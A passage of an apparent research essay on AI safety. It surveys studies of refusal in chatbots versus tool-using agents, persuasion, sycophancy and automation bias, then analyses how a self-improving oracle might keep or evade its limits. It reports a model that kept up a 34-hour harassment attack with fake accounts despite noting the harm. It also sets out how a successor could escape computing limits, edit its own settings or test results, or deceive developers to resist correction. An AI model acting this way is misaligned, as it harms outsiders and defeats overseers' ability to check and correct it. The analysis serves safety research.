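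The researchers also tested each change separately. Telling a model to behave as an agent, without giving it tools, had little consistent effect. Showing it the tools while asking for an ordinary written reply lowered the refusal rate in every model, to 55.1% in Llama-3.1-8B. A chatbot with tools available may therefore be less cautious even when its user wants only an answer. The researchers could still tell about as well as before, from the networks' internal states, whether a request was harmful, but a request had to register as more harmful before the model refused it. They measured compliance differently in chat and in tool use, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

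Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote matched requests about finance, healthcare, education and law for five open models. They focused on requests that a model had refused in chat, and found that between 10% and 52% of these led to an unsafe action when tools were available. This range counts only cases where the chatbot did better, so it is not strong evidence that acting is more dangerous, and the rest of their data is more mixed.

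| Model | Harmful requests not refused in chat | Harmful requests leading to an unsafe tool action | Unsafe actions among requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24.7% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.7% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 33.3% | 11.2% | 9.8% |

The last three models were more likely to fail to refuse a harmful request as chatbots than to take an unsafe action as agents. This doesn't make them safer as agents, because a chatbot that fails to refuse may still give a useless reply, and an agent may avoid an unsafe action because it is bad at using its tools. Command R used a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, but all of those uses were unsafe. A more capable model with the same tendencies would do more damage. Safety reminders in the instructions helped some models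 much more than others. They cut unsafe actions on previously refused requests from 25% to 3% in Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen3-14B.

A model can refuse a request in words and still act on it in the same reply. In seven open models, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, found a written refusal alongside 33.6% of the harmful tool calls. Anyone who read only the text would have thought the model had declined. Still, training models to refuse in plain text also made them less likely to start harmful tool calls, so the two kinds of refusal are connected.

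### When the agent only writes answers

In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) put four OpenAI models into five scaffolds built for scientific work and gave each combination 50 harmful chemistry requests. They took three written answers to each request and counted the request if automated judges found at least one answer harmful. They did not count harmful actions. The results for requests made directly, without any attempt to trick the model, were as follows:

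| System | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2% | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| CACTUS | 4% | 8% | 14% | 2% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% | 8% | 10% | 4% |
| Biomni | 24% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| STELLA | 2% | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| DrugAgent | 72% | 50% | 28% | 4% |

DrugAgent made GPT-5.2 far more likely to give a harmful answer to a direct request, while STELLA made no difference. Both are agent scaffolds, so the move from chatbot to agent can't explain the change by itself. Lee and colleagues don't know which parts of the scaffolds were responsible. The newest model was no more likely to answer direct requests harmfully in any scaffold, but every scaffold made it easier to trick when an attacker kept rewording a request based on its earlier replies.

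GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused 46% of the direct requests on its own and only 8.7% inside DrugAgent, but gave harmful answers at the same rate in both cases, so refusal rates alone would have been misleading. An answer can contain no refusal and still be incomplete or wrong, so some of the low rates of harmful answers in the table may reflect poor chemistry rather than caution. The judges were all copies of GPT-5.5, and no chemist checked whether the harmful answers would have worked.

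### What else changes when a model acts

Acting usually comes with other changes, such as a longer task, less time to think and a goal that the model is already pursuing. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tried to isolate some of these changes with 248 short scenarios. In one, a hospital will receive a bonus if its average emergency-room wait is below 30 minutes. The true figure is 38, and an employee called Dana could lose her job without the bonus. As an observer, the model first chose what Dana should do. In a separate session, it played Dana and chose from the same options.

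OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, judged that Dana should enter the true figure, but when it played Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts. In about one in five of the scenarios that Reblitz-Richardson used to measure the gap between judging and acting, the model usually took the action it had judged wrong. It acted only by writing the letter of an option, so access to real systems can't have caused the difference.

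Part of the cause was probably that the model could reason before it judged but had to reply with a single letter when it acted. When Reblitz-Richardson had it reason about the stakes before acting, its choices moved back towards its own judgement. Reasoning for a similar length about something unrelated had less effect. However, reasoning about the stakes mainly made the model follow the written rule, even in scenarios where doing so hurt someone who wasn't present.

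Training also mattered. Meta and the research institute Ai2 each trained a chatbot from the same Llama-3.1 weights. The actions of Meta's chatbot conflicted with its own judgements, but the test detected no such conflict in Ai2's. This is good evidence that developers can reduce the problem in small models, but the AISI results concern much longer tasks and more capable systems.

Other studies have found only a small gap between what models say and what they do. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), agents always promised to comply with a policy, then broke it under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compares the decisions two models stated with what they did next. A program that guessed each decision from ordinary text found mismatches in 26.4% and 22.0% of cases. When the models marked their decisions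 with an explicit tag, the rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%, so most of the apparent gap had come from misreading the text.

An agent's stated decision is therefore a good guide to its next step, but its answers in a separate conversation are a poor guide to its conduct. This means a developer can't find out whether an agent is safe by asking it. *AgentHabit* (2026) found a mismatch between answers and conduct even in everyday tasks. When asked how they usually work, 14 models reported in every response that they qualify their conclusions, but in recorded tasks they did so 31.3% of the time.

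### Harm that needs only an answer

Text can do harm without a scaffold that turns it into commands, because people act on what they read. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models that had been told to persuade them. A model set up to be as persuasive as possible moved people's agreement by an average of about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among those who had disagreed at first.

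Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual mattered much less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This supports the concern behind oracle design about rewarding a model for changing people's minds.

Effects on candidate choice were smaller. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar conversations in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about ten points. In both studies, people had agreed to talk to a chatbot that the researchers had told to persuade them. The experiments show what a model can do through text, but they do not measure how often chatbots try to persuade people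 without being told to.

Chatbots flatter users without any such instruction. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, with about 1,600 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the flattering answers as better. If developers train models on ratings like these, they will reward harmful flattery.

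Answers can also help malicious users. In plain chat, the open models that Gupta and colleagues tested failed to refuse between a quarter and just over half of harmful requests. The stronger models that Lee and colleagues tested gave harmful answers to far fewer direct requests, but they all gave some.

### How well people check advice

Karnofsky's tools depend on a person who can reject bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists, who classified breast scans after seeing what they believed was an AI system's suggestion. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

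Suppose the suggestions are right 90% of the time and these rates hold. The experienced radiologists would be right on about 79% of the scans, compared with 90% if they accepted every suggestion. They would still catch almost half of the system's errors, which could justify the extra mistakes if a few of those errors were disastrous. The value of a human check therefore depends heavily on whether people can recognise the most serious errors.

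People can also fail to get good advice from a system that can give it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, gave almost 1,300 people descriptions of medical problems. Language models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. Some had left out important symptoms or overlooked correct suggestions.

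Checking would have been difficult in the AISI case as well. When models attacked in replays of the incident, they considered harm to real people in their written reasoning in only 11% to 57% of the runs, depending on the model. Järviniemi and colleagues say that one of Anthropic's automatic monitors would probably have missed a similar incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A hurried human reviewer could miss it for the same reason.

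The highest-stakes uses so far have been military. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, American forces used Maven, a Palantir targeting system that draws on AI. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran War Was Betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people worked in parallel, so individual decisions could take longer than that. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

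AI's role in that strike is disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence of a fault in its software, Outlook India reported in September. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

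Without those findings, nobody outside the investigation can say whether AI selected the school, repeated an old error in a database or had nothing to do with it. If the reports of over-reliance are right, a person made the final decision at Minab and that safeguard still failed. If old intelligence was the whole cause, the strike could have happened without AI. Either way, human approval offers little protection when the people giving it don't have time to check the information.

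### What acting adds

The AISI incident shows fairly clearly what permission to act contributed. Mythos 5 could open accounts, submit code and answer objections for 34 hours without anyone approving each step. As a tool, it would have had to ask a tester to set up a fake account and use it to pressure a stranger, and most testers would have noticed the problem. Human checks work best against steps like this, which are few and easy to recognise as improper.

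Acting also lets one mistake spread further. A chatbot that gives bad advice about deleting files harms the users who follow it, but an agent with the same fault can delete every customer's files before anyone notices. Some actions, such as publishing private records, are impossible to undo. A tool can recommend them too, but people have a chance to object before someone carries them out.

The underlying errors don't depend on acting. Mythos 5 also gave the false conclusion about the maintainer when its only job was to investigate and report. Much of the attack was text meant to mislead its readers, including messages from fake accounts pressuring the maintainer and instructions to trick AI coding assistants. The model could still have misled readers if its access had been removed.

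Today's chatbots are also poor evidence about the oracles that researchers have proposed, because developers trained the chatbots partly for user approval and often for tasks that involve acting. Their flattery is evidence against that training, but not against a counterfactual oracle or Bengio's predictor, whose designs remove the reward for pleasing or persuading people. The studies of human error are much more relevant to oracles, because people would still read the answers. A more accurate oracle's rare mistakes might even be harder to catch, since readers would get used to trusting it.

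### An experiment that would settle it

The three arrangements suggested earlier for testing Gwern's economic claim (advice only, approval of risky steps, and working alone) would also work here, with harm to outsiders as the main outcome measured. In each simulated job, the easiest way to succeed would hurt somebody. The adviser would have to recommend what to do next, a question the AISI study did not include. All three versions would need the same notes, visible tools and time to reason.

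Researchers would record every harmful recommendation before a person accepted or rejected it. If the adviser recommended harmful actions as often as the independent agent took them, any safety advantage of tools would come from the people reviewing the advice. If it recommended them much less often, having the model give advice instead of acting would itself make the model safer, even with a careless reviewer.

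Researchers would also need to vary the training. They could start from one set of weights and train one version only to predict and another on human approval and agent tasks. Reblitz-Richardson made a similar comparison between two chatbots built on Llama-3.1. If only the second version gave manipulative or harmful advice, that would support the designers of oracles.

Such an experiment would need about 430 jobs in each group to distinguish a 10% rate of harm from a 5% rate with reasonable confidence. The AISI study had 25 runs at each level. Rarer harms would require many more jobs. The jobs would also have to be realistic enough that the model couldn't distinguish the test from real use, and AISI was still struggling with that in late 2026.

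## Whether a self-improving oracle must model the purpose of its constraints

An oracle's limits protect people only while they apply to the version in use, so if an oracle helps design its successor, the limits must carry over to the new version. Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed this problem in May 2011, and Tallinn listed three possibilities for a powerful oracle. It might be unable to predict what changes to its own code and hardware would do, in which case he thought it was not really more powerful than its creators. It might predict those effects better than its developers could, and make the changes. Or it might be able to improve itself but not do so.

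At first Tallinn assumed that an oracle of the last kind would need protective mechanisms to control its use of resources or its ability to examine itself. Karnofsky didn't see why a program that only prints predictions would need any. Two days later Tallinn broadened the case to include an oracle that lacked any drive to improve itself. But that oracle would stay the same only until its developers asked it for a better version. Tallinn expected them to do so because software teams are always looking for programming talent, he wrote, and an early AGI would be a good source of it.

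Karnofsky agreed that developers would ask for improvements and consider them, much as a driver considers a suggested route. He doubted that a program could improve itself unaided, because he didn't see how it would judge the "goodness" of possible changes to its code without a formal account of what general intelligence consists of. He thought evolution had produced the human method of prediction by millions of years of trial and error, which no program could repeat. Tallinn replied that human thinking is a recent product of evolution and probably far from the best possible, since evolution had to build it out of unsuitable materials and selected for the survival of genes rather than for good reasoning.

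Developers now mostly use tests to judge which version of a system is better, and they don't need a theory of intelligence to see that one version solves more problems than another. But a test measures only what its designers include. If it measures only accuracy, a change that removes a safety limit can look like an improvement. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned in 2012 that controls on a self-improving oracle must also hold for its next version.

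### One machine and sixty seconds

Suppose developers don't want to release an oracle's answers if they depend on more work than anyone could check. Their reviewers can check about one machine-minute of work per answer, so the developers limit the oracle to one machine and 60 seconds per answer. They ask it to design a successor that is more accurate on a fixed test, and it finds three candidates.

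| Design | Computing per answer | Test accuracy | Obeys the wording of the limits? | Can reviewers check the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single program | 1 machine-minute | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| Unlimited program | 100 machine-minutes | 94% | No | No |
| Ten copies that share the work | 10 machine-minutes | 93% | Yes, each copy does | No |

The winner depends on how the developers impose the limits.

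Developers could enforce the limits from outside, by providing only one machine and cutting off every answer after 60 seconds. If they run the test under the same conditions, the unlimited program never finishes and the ten copies don't have enough machines to run on. The single program therefore wins, without the oracle needing any information about the limits. This works as long as the successor can't affect the enforcement. A barrier strong enough for the present version may be too weak for a more capable one, especially if developers let the oracle maintain the software that enforces the limits.

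The developers might instead put the limits in a settings file that the oracle can edit along with the rest of its code, and reward it only for accuracy. The unlimited program then scores highest, at 94%, compared with 93% for the ten copies and 90% for the single program. The oracle doesn't need any view about the limits to remove them, because its code simply scores better without them.

A third approach is to write the limits into the score, so that any program that uses more than one machine or runs for more than 60 seconds scores zero. This eliminates the unlimited program, but the ten copies now win with 93%. Finally, the developers could score designs by the purpose of the limits and reject any whose work the reviewers couldn't check. Only the single program passes this test, but a person or system then has to judge what reviewers can check in a design nobody has seen before.

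### What goal preservation preserves

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals. Such a system judges possible futures by its current goals, which are more likely to be achieved if its later versions share them. If this were true of an oracle, one might hope its safety would carry over to its successors automatically.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when the argument holds. They imagined an agent that plays chess through a text interface and is rewarded for winning. A bug in the interface lets the agent replace its utility function with one that gives every situation the highest possible score. Whether the agent makes the replacement depends on how it evaluates the future.

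A hedonistic agent judges each future situation by the utility function it will have at that time. If it plays chess, it will replace its utility function with one that scores every position as perfect, and afterwards may care only about preventing anyone from reversing the change. An ignorant agent predicts the future as if its present program will keep making the decisions, however it modifies itself. It therefore rates a harmful modification as highly as no modification, and may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent predicts how the modification will change its later behaviour, and judges the result by its present utility function. It leaves the function alone, because a version of itself that scored every position as perfect would play bad chess.

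The same comparison applies to the oracle. Suppose its score for each step is its accuracy, from 0 to 1, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. A constant score of s then adds up to s / (1 − 0.9), or 10s.

| Redesign | Value by the present score | Value by the successor's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the limits (90% accuracy) | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Remove the limits (94% accuracy) | 9.4 | 9.4 |
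| Count every answer as perfect, then guess on yes-or-no questions | 5.0 | 10.0 |

A hedonistic oracle would change its utility function to count every answer as perfect. A realistic one would reject that change but would still remove the limits on its computing. Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts out making the best choices by its original utility function, every version it turns itself into will keep doing so in the situations it actually reaches. Their model doesn't include limits on computing, but their reasoning carries over. This result covers only the utility function, so a realistic oracle would treat any limit the function leaves out as an obstacle to a higher score.

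Their theorem also doesn't cover tampering with evidence. A realistic chess agent might leave its utility function alone but alter the chess program to report false wins. The oracle could similarly edit its test results.

An agent that preserves its goals can also preserve mistakes in them. Everitt and colleagues noted that a realistic agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified utility function, and that an agent built to learn its goals gradually might modify itself to stop learning. Writing the limits into the oracle's goals would therefore make the limits more durable, along with any errors in their wording.

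### Keeping the words and losing the purpose

The ten-copy design is an invented example, but automated design has produced similar surprises. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One resulting circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio to pick up oscillating signals from nearby computers. It met the specification but didn't do what the researchers had in mind.

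Better wording would prevent the ten-copy design. The developers could limit the total computing behind each answer to one machine-minute, however many programs share it. Careful drafting might be enough if they only wanted to limit computing. But they want reviewers to be able to check the work, and computing time is only a rough measure of that. A successor could stay within one machine-minute and still record its reasoning in a dense notation that no reviewer could read.

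The developers could keep adding rules that penalise unreadable notation and each new trick they discover. Soares and colleagues were sceptical of this approach for agents that have an incentive to mislead people. They compared it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. A penalty for deception leaves the incentive in place, so the agent will look for ways of influencing people that don't fit the penalty's definition of deception. They argued that running such a search is dangerous even if one expects it to fail.

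The comparison is not exact, because an oracle searching for more accurate designs isn't necessarily trying to mislead anyone. But a search over enough designs can find gaps in a rule without looking for them, since designs that exploit a gap can use more computing power and so tend to score better.

A rule can also lose its intended meaning when the system's concepts change. Suppose the original oracle ran on a single computer in a laboratory, and "machine" in its code referred to that computer. Its successor runs in a data centre, where "machine" refers to a virtual machine, defined by software, that can draw on 1,000 processors at once. The rule still allows the successor to use one machine for 60 seconds, but that now permits perhaps 1,000 times as much work.

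Someone who knew the rule's purpose could adapt it to a successor, although the words "one machine" and "60 seconds" give no reason to change it. If the old computer performed 10^15 operations a second, the limit amounted to 6 × 10^16 operations per answer, so a successor on hardware ten times as fast should stop after six seconds. Even the new limit would need checking, because a better algorithm might do more reasoning with each operation and give the reviewers more to read.

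The best argument for having the oracle model the purpose of its limits is that no list of rules will anticipate every future design. If an oracle redesigned itself hundreds of times a day, people couldn't update the rules quickly enough, so the oracle would have to work out for itself what the old limits required of each new design.

### A rule as evidence of what its makers wanted

It is hard to find anyone who says outright that a self-improving oracle must model the purpose of its constraints. Yudkowsky came close in 2001 with a design for self-improving AI in general. He compared three ways a system might represent its goal, and these apply equally well to an oracle's constraints.

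If the oracle aimed to satisfy whatever its rule file contains, it could succeed by emptying the file. If it aimed instead at the file's present content, "one machine and 60 seconds", it would have no reason to empty the file, but it would also defend the wording against developers who tried to improve it. Yudkowsky preferred an approach he called external reference semantics, in which the system treats the wording as an estimate of something outside itself, in this case what the developers were trying to achieve. The system would then treat a correction from the developers as useful information rather than a threat.

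He illustrated it with a plan that has a 90% chance of fitting the current description of the goal, when that description has a 90% chance of being right. The plan then has an 81% chance of achieving the intended goal, ignoring the chance that it succeeds by luck when the description is wrong. If talking with the developers could raise confidence in the description to 99%, the plan's chance of success would rise to about 89%. A system that reasons this way has a motive to ask questions and to avoid doing anything that would stop people from answering them.

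Causal validity semantics extends the idea from the goal to the system's whole design. The system would trace how its code came about, from the programmers' intentions through their decisions to their keystrokes. It would treat any error along the way as having no authority, just as a person who meant to type "friendly" and sees "frqendly" replaces the q with an i. If the programmers later decided that causal validity semantics had been a mistake, the system should ideally agree and replace that too.

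Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* gives a rough account of when an AI needs each of these features. It needs external reference semantics once it can resist changes to its goals, or can conceive that protecting them from all change would best fulfil them. It needs causal validity semantics later, when it can conceive of a crisis in its own philosophy. An oracle that evaluates changes to its own objective could well have reached the earlier stage, even if it can only print text.

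In a 2002 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky wrote that he had been looking for a strategy that would work despite any failure he could imagine, though he admitted that enough coordinated errors could break any system. He illustrated the kind of strategy he wanted with a dialogue between a programmer and an AI called Aileen, about programmers who are horrified to find that they have built an AI's goals all wrong.

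He never turned the idea into an algorithm, and in 2001 he called his main conclusion very tentative. *Corrigibility*, which he wrote with Soares and colleagues in 2015, says that an ideal system would somehow understand that it might be flawed, but that nobody was close to describing such a system mathematically.

They also explained why uncertainty about goals isn't enough. Suppose programmers tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction and let it learn what satisfies them. The programmers assume that if something goes wrong, they can express their dissatisfaction. The system might instead investigate whether opiates or stimulants make people feel more satisfied, and resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. It is uncertain about what satisfies people, but not about whether it should maximise satisfaction. An oracle that learned the purpose of its limits by a fixed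 method could have the same problem if the method was wrong.

### When developers choose the successor

The oracle doesn't have to model the purpose of its constraints if people decide which successor to use. Karnofsky described such an arrangement, in which developers ask an AGI for improvements and consider them. He told Tallinn he couldn't imagine being confident enough in the safety of an AGI that had modified itself beyond recognition, even if researchers had thoroughly checked the method it used. Drexler's AI services also improve without any service rewriting itself. Byrnes thought improvement with people in the loop would be slower but probably good enough.

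In the example, the developers could inspect all three designs and reject two of them without understanding every detail. A meter on the power supply would show that the ten copies use about ten times as much electricity per answer as the single program. The developers know what the limits are for, so they can write a new rule for each generation as its hardware and methods change.

The main difficulty is that choosing the best-scoring design favours designs whose violations the inspection misses. Suppose one design in 100 gets around the limits in a way the developers can't detect. A batch of 100 designs will then contain at least one such design with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the extra computing it gains by getting around the limits gives it a higher score than the designs that stay within them, the developers will probably choose it, and it will help to design the next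 generation. This becomes more likely as the developers consider more designs.

A careful team can reduce the risk by investigating an unexplained jump from 90% to 93% and refusing to use any design whose gains it doesn't understand. It could also run the final test on isolated hardware that physically can't supply more than one machine-minute. These precautions take time, so a team racing a competitor will be tempted to skip some of them.

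People may also need help understanding the designs. If they ask the oracle whether its proposal would defeat the purpose of the limits, it has to model that purpose to give a useful answer. So the case for leaving the choice to people is most convincing when they can evaluate designs with instruments and tests that don't depend on the oracle's explanations, and much less so when the designs are too complicated for anyone to evaluate without the oracle.

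### Knowing a purpose without sharing it

Accurately modelling the developers' purpose doesn't give the oracle a reason to serve that purpose. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that maximises a utility function U and discovers that its programmers meant to give it a different one, U*. The agent still maximises U, and switching to U* would lead to worse results according to U, so by default it has an incentive to prevent the switch. It may also have an incentive to make the programmers believe that U and U* are the same. In the worst case, it could act as if it were maximising U* until it was powerful enough to avoid correction.

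In the UK AI Security Institute's replays of the July 2026 incident, Claude Mythos 5 answered that its attack would harm a real person and still continued it. This is one model in an unusual setting, but it makes it hard to assume that a system that can explain a limit will respect it.

Knowing a constraint's purpose can even make it easier to evade. An oracle that is rewarded only for accuracy and has learned what reviewers look for is better able to find a design they will approve by mistake. To explain the purpose fully, developers would have to describe how much work the reviewers can check and what they tend to miss, so a developer who isn't sure what a system aims at has a reason to withhold some of this information. Some developers still train models on the reasons for their rules, hoping the models will apply those reasons in situations the rules don't cover.

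The fourth way of imposing the limits avoids this problem only because it includes the purpose in the score. The oracle has to predict that reviewers couldn't follow the ten copies, and the score has to count that prediction against the design.

### Corrigibility and successors

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. It should at least let them change it or switch it off, and it should not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. As it modifies itself, it should preserve people's ability to correct it, and it should create new agents only if they are corrigible too. Corrigibility is less demanding than understanding the purpose of every limit, because the developers could fix any limit the system had misread.

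To see whether a utility function could produce this behaviour, the researchers studied an agent with a shutdown button. They wanted a function U with five properties:

1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent this.
3. It has no incentive to cause it.
4. It builds successors only if they also obey the button.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal, which they write as U_N.

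The obvious way to make an agent shut down when somebody presses the button is to reward it for doing so, but the size of the reward is hard to choose. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 points, there is a 20% chance of someone pressing the button, and the agent loses one point if it talks people out of pressing it. If shutting down is worth nothing, the agent expects 8 points if it leaves people alone and 9 if it talks them out of it. If shutting down is worth 20 points, it expects 12 if it leaves them alone and at least 19 if it provokes them into pressing the button, assuming that provoking them loses it no more than one point. It might provoke them by behaving badly on purpose.

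Armstrong's method of utility indifference adjusts the reward so that the agent has nothing to gain either way. If someone presses the button, the agent receives U_S, a score for shutting down properly, plus a correction:

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

Here a is the agent's earlier action, and E is the expected value. With the correction, the agent's expected total is E[U_N | not pressed, a] whether or not anyone presses the button. In the example, the agent now expects 10 points if it leaves people alone and 9 if it gives up a point to influence them either way.

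The correction also removes the incentive to build successors that obey the button. Suppose one successor scores 94 and ignores the button, while another scores 93.9 and obeys it. With the original agent's compensation, the first is worth 94 points and the second 93.9, whatever the developers do. Soares and colleagues proved that this version of the agent will choose the disobedient successor however small its advantage and however heavily U_S penalizes losing the ability to shut down, because the correction rises by the same amount as the penalty.

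Another odd effect of the method is that it gives the agent a reason to cause its own shutdown after bad news. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 points to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5 points. But it could build a small arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the formula would give the agent 10 points whether or not the button is pressed.

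Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical situations might fix the problem with the coin. The problem with successors looked harder because properties 4 and 5 conflict. Building a successor that shuts down reliably takes effort that the agent could spend on its normal goal, and the five properties don't determine how much effort is worthwhile. An agent that put preserving the button above everything else might spend most of its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

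Keeping the oracle's limits lowers its accuracy by four percentage points, which the developers consider acceptable. The oracle could reach that judgment itself only if it had some measure of what the limits achieve. For example, if it knew that reviewers had caught a dangerous error in one answer out of 1,000, it could compare the value of catching that error with the value of the 40 additional correct answers it would give without the limits. A rule stated without its purpose doesn't supply this information. However, the developers could make the comparison themselves and give the oracle a fixed instruction to accept the loss of accuracy.

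### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

Even if developers solve all this and build an oracle that shares the purpose of its limits, it still has to judge whether its successor will share that purpose. In an online discussion, *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, one participant suggested that a system should accept a change to its decision procedure only if the change came with a proof of safety. Another replied that the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) had started with this idea.

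The difficulty appears when the successor follows the same policy. A less capable oracle can't predict every change a more capable successor will make, so it needs a general guarantee that any change the successor proves safe is in fact safe. If both use the same system of logic, the oracle has to use that system to prove that the system itself is reliable.

Löb's theorem prevents this. Write □S for "the system can prove S". The logician Martin Löb showed that if a system can prove □S → S (if the system can prove S, then S is true), it can already prove S. The oracle can therefore only guarantee the truth of a statement its successor might prove if the oracle can prove that statement itself. If it could give this guarantee for every statement, it could prove every statement, including false ones.

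Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, called this the Löbian obstacle. They wanted agents that would approve the construction of similar agents with similar goals, which would in turn approve their own successors. An oracle can prove that a successor with a weaker logic is reliable, but that successor could approve only one with a still weaker logic. If each redesign lowered the logic's strength by one level, an oracle with ten levels to lose would have none left after ten redesigns. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but considered the underlying problem only partly solved.

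Real AI systems make estimates about their successors and rarely prove anything about them. Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketched some first results for such agents in *Understanding Trust*. In their terms, an earlier version of an agent trusts a later version if the earlier one, given the chance, would not prefer to modify the later one.

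They first considered an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, deciding how it will respond to every possible observation. They assumed that the world is fair, meaning that the outcome depends only on what the agent does and not on how its program works. Any policy that includes self-modification then has an equivalent without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They found this result unsatisfying because the agent makes every decision in advance, so it never has to trust a later version of itself.

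They then considered an agent that chooses each action separately, without knowing exactly what its later versions will do. This is more realistic, but the versions may fail to coordinate. Suppose someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second attempt, and asks again. The agent receives $10 if it pressed green both times, $5 if it pressed red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it believes that its other self pressed red with probability q, the expected payoff is 5q dollars for pressing red and 10(1 − q) dollars for pressing green, so it will press red whenever q is more than two-thirds, even though pressing green twice would be better.

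Demski and colleagues proved that this agent also has no strict preference for modifying itself, provided that it never gets stuck in such a trap. They said this condition amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good, which they had hoped to explain. They presented all their results as preliminary sketches.

None of this mathematics requires the oracle to model why its developers wanted a limit. An oracle that trusts its successor will pass on whatever goal and interpretation of its limits it has, so if it has misread "one machine and 60 seconds", its successors will inherit the mistake. Trust between versions makes the oracle safer only if the original version has the right goal or people can still correct it.

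### An oracle without a self

An oracle that models the purpose of its limits has to represent people's intentions, the effects of redesigning itself, and itself as the system those people meant to limit. Deceiving its developers would require the same abilities, which makes it harder to regard such an oracle as a simple tool.

A self-improving oracle that models the purpose of its constraints is still a tool by Karnofsky's definition, provided that it only displays a design and people decide whether to build it. Under Bostrom's definition, the answer depends on how the system uses that purpose. If the oracle only predicts what reviewers could check, it need not have any goal. If it chooses its successor so that reviewers will be able to check later answers, it is selecting an output for its consequences and is therefore goal-directed. Its goal may be good, but it might find that influencing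 the reviewers is an easier way to reach it.

In 2019 Byrnes proposed the opposite approach, an oracle that models the world but not itself as something that computes and affects the world. To look for a cancer treatment, people would ask it for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers a cure in the next ten years. It might describe a scientist who combines two therapies, and people could then try the combination. The oracle couldn't plan around the effects of its answer because its model of the world wouldn't include that answer.

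People could improve the oracle in the same way, by asking for a scenario in which researchers discover a better learning algorithm. The oracle would have no limits of its own to reason about, so the developers would have to apply the limits to whatever they built. Byrnes's design therefore depends on the developers' ability to evaluate each successor. The oracle could still suggest the ten copies, even if it has no interest in its own future, because that design wins under the developers' method of scoring successors.

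It might also be hard to keep a capable oracle unaware of itself. An oracle that helps with AI research needs detailed knowledge of AI systems, the effects of those systems' predictions, and the companies that build them. Some of that knowledge would closely describe the oracle itself, so it might start predicting its own announcements, like the machine in Demski's story.

A design like Bengio's could use knowledge of a purpose without making that purpose any system's goal. One system would propose successors, and a separate predictor would estimate whether the developers would object to a design if they fully understood it. The predictor would need a good model of the developers' purposes, but it wouldn't choose between designs, and its training wouldn't reward it according to which one was chosen. People would still have to avoid simply taking the highest-scoring design that passed this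 check, because that would favour designs whose problems the predictor had missed.

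## What self-improving tools have done in practice

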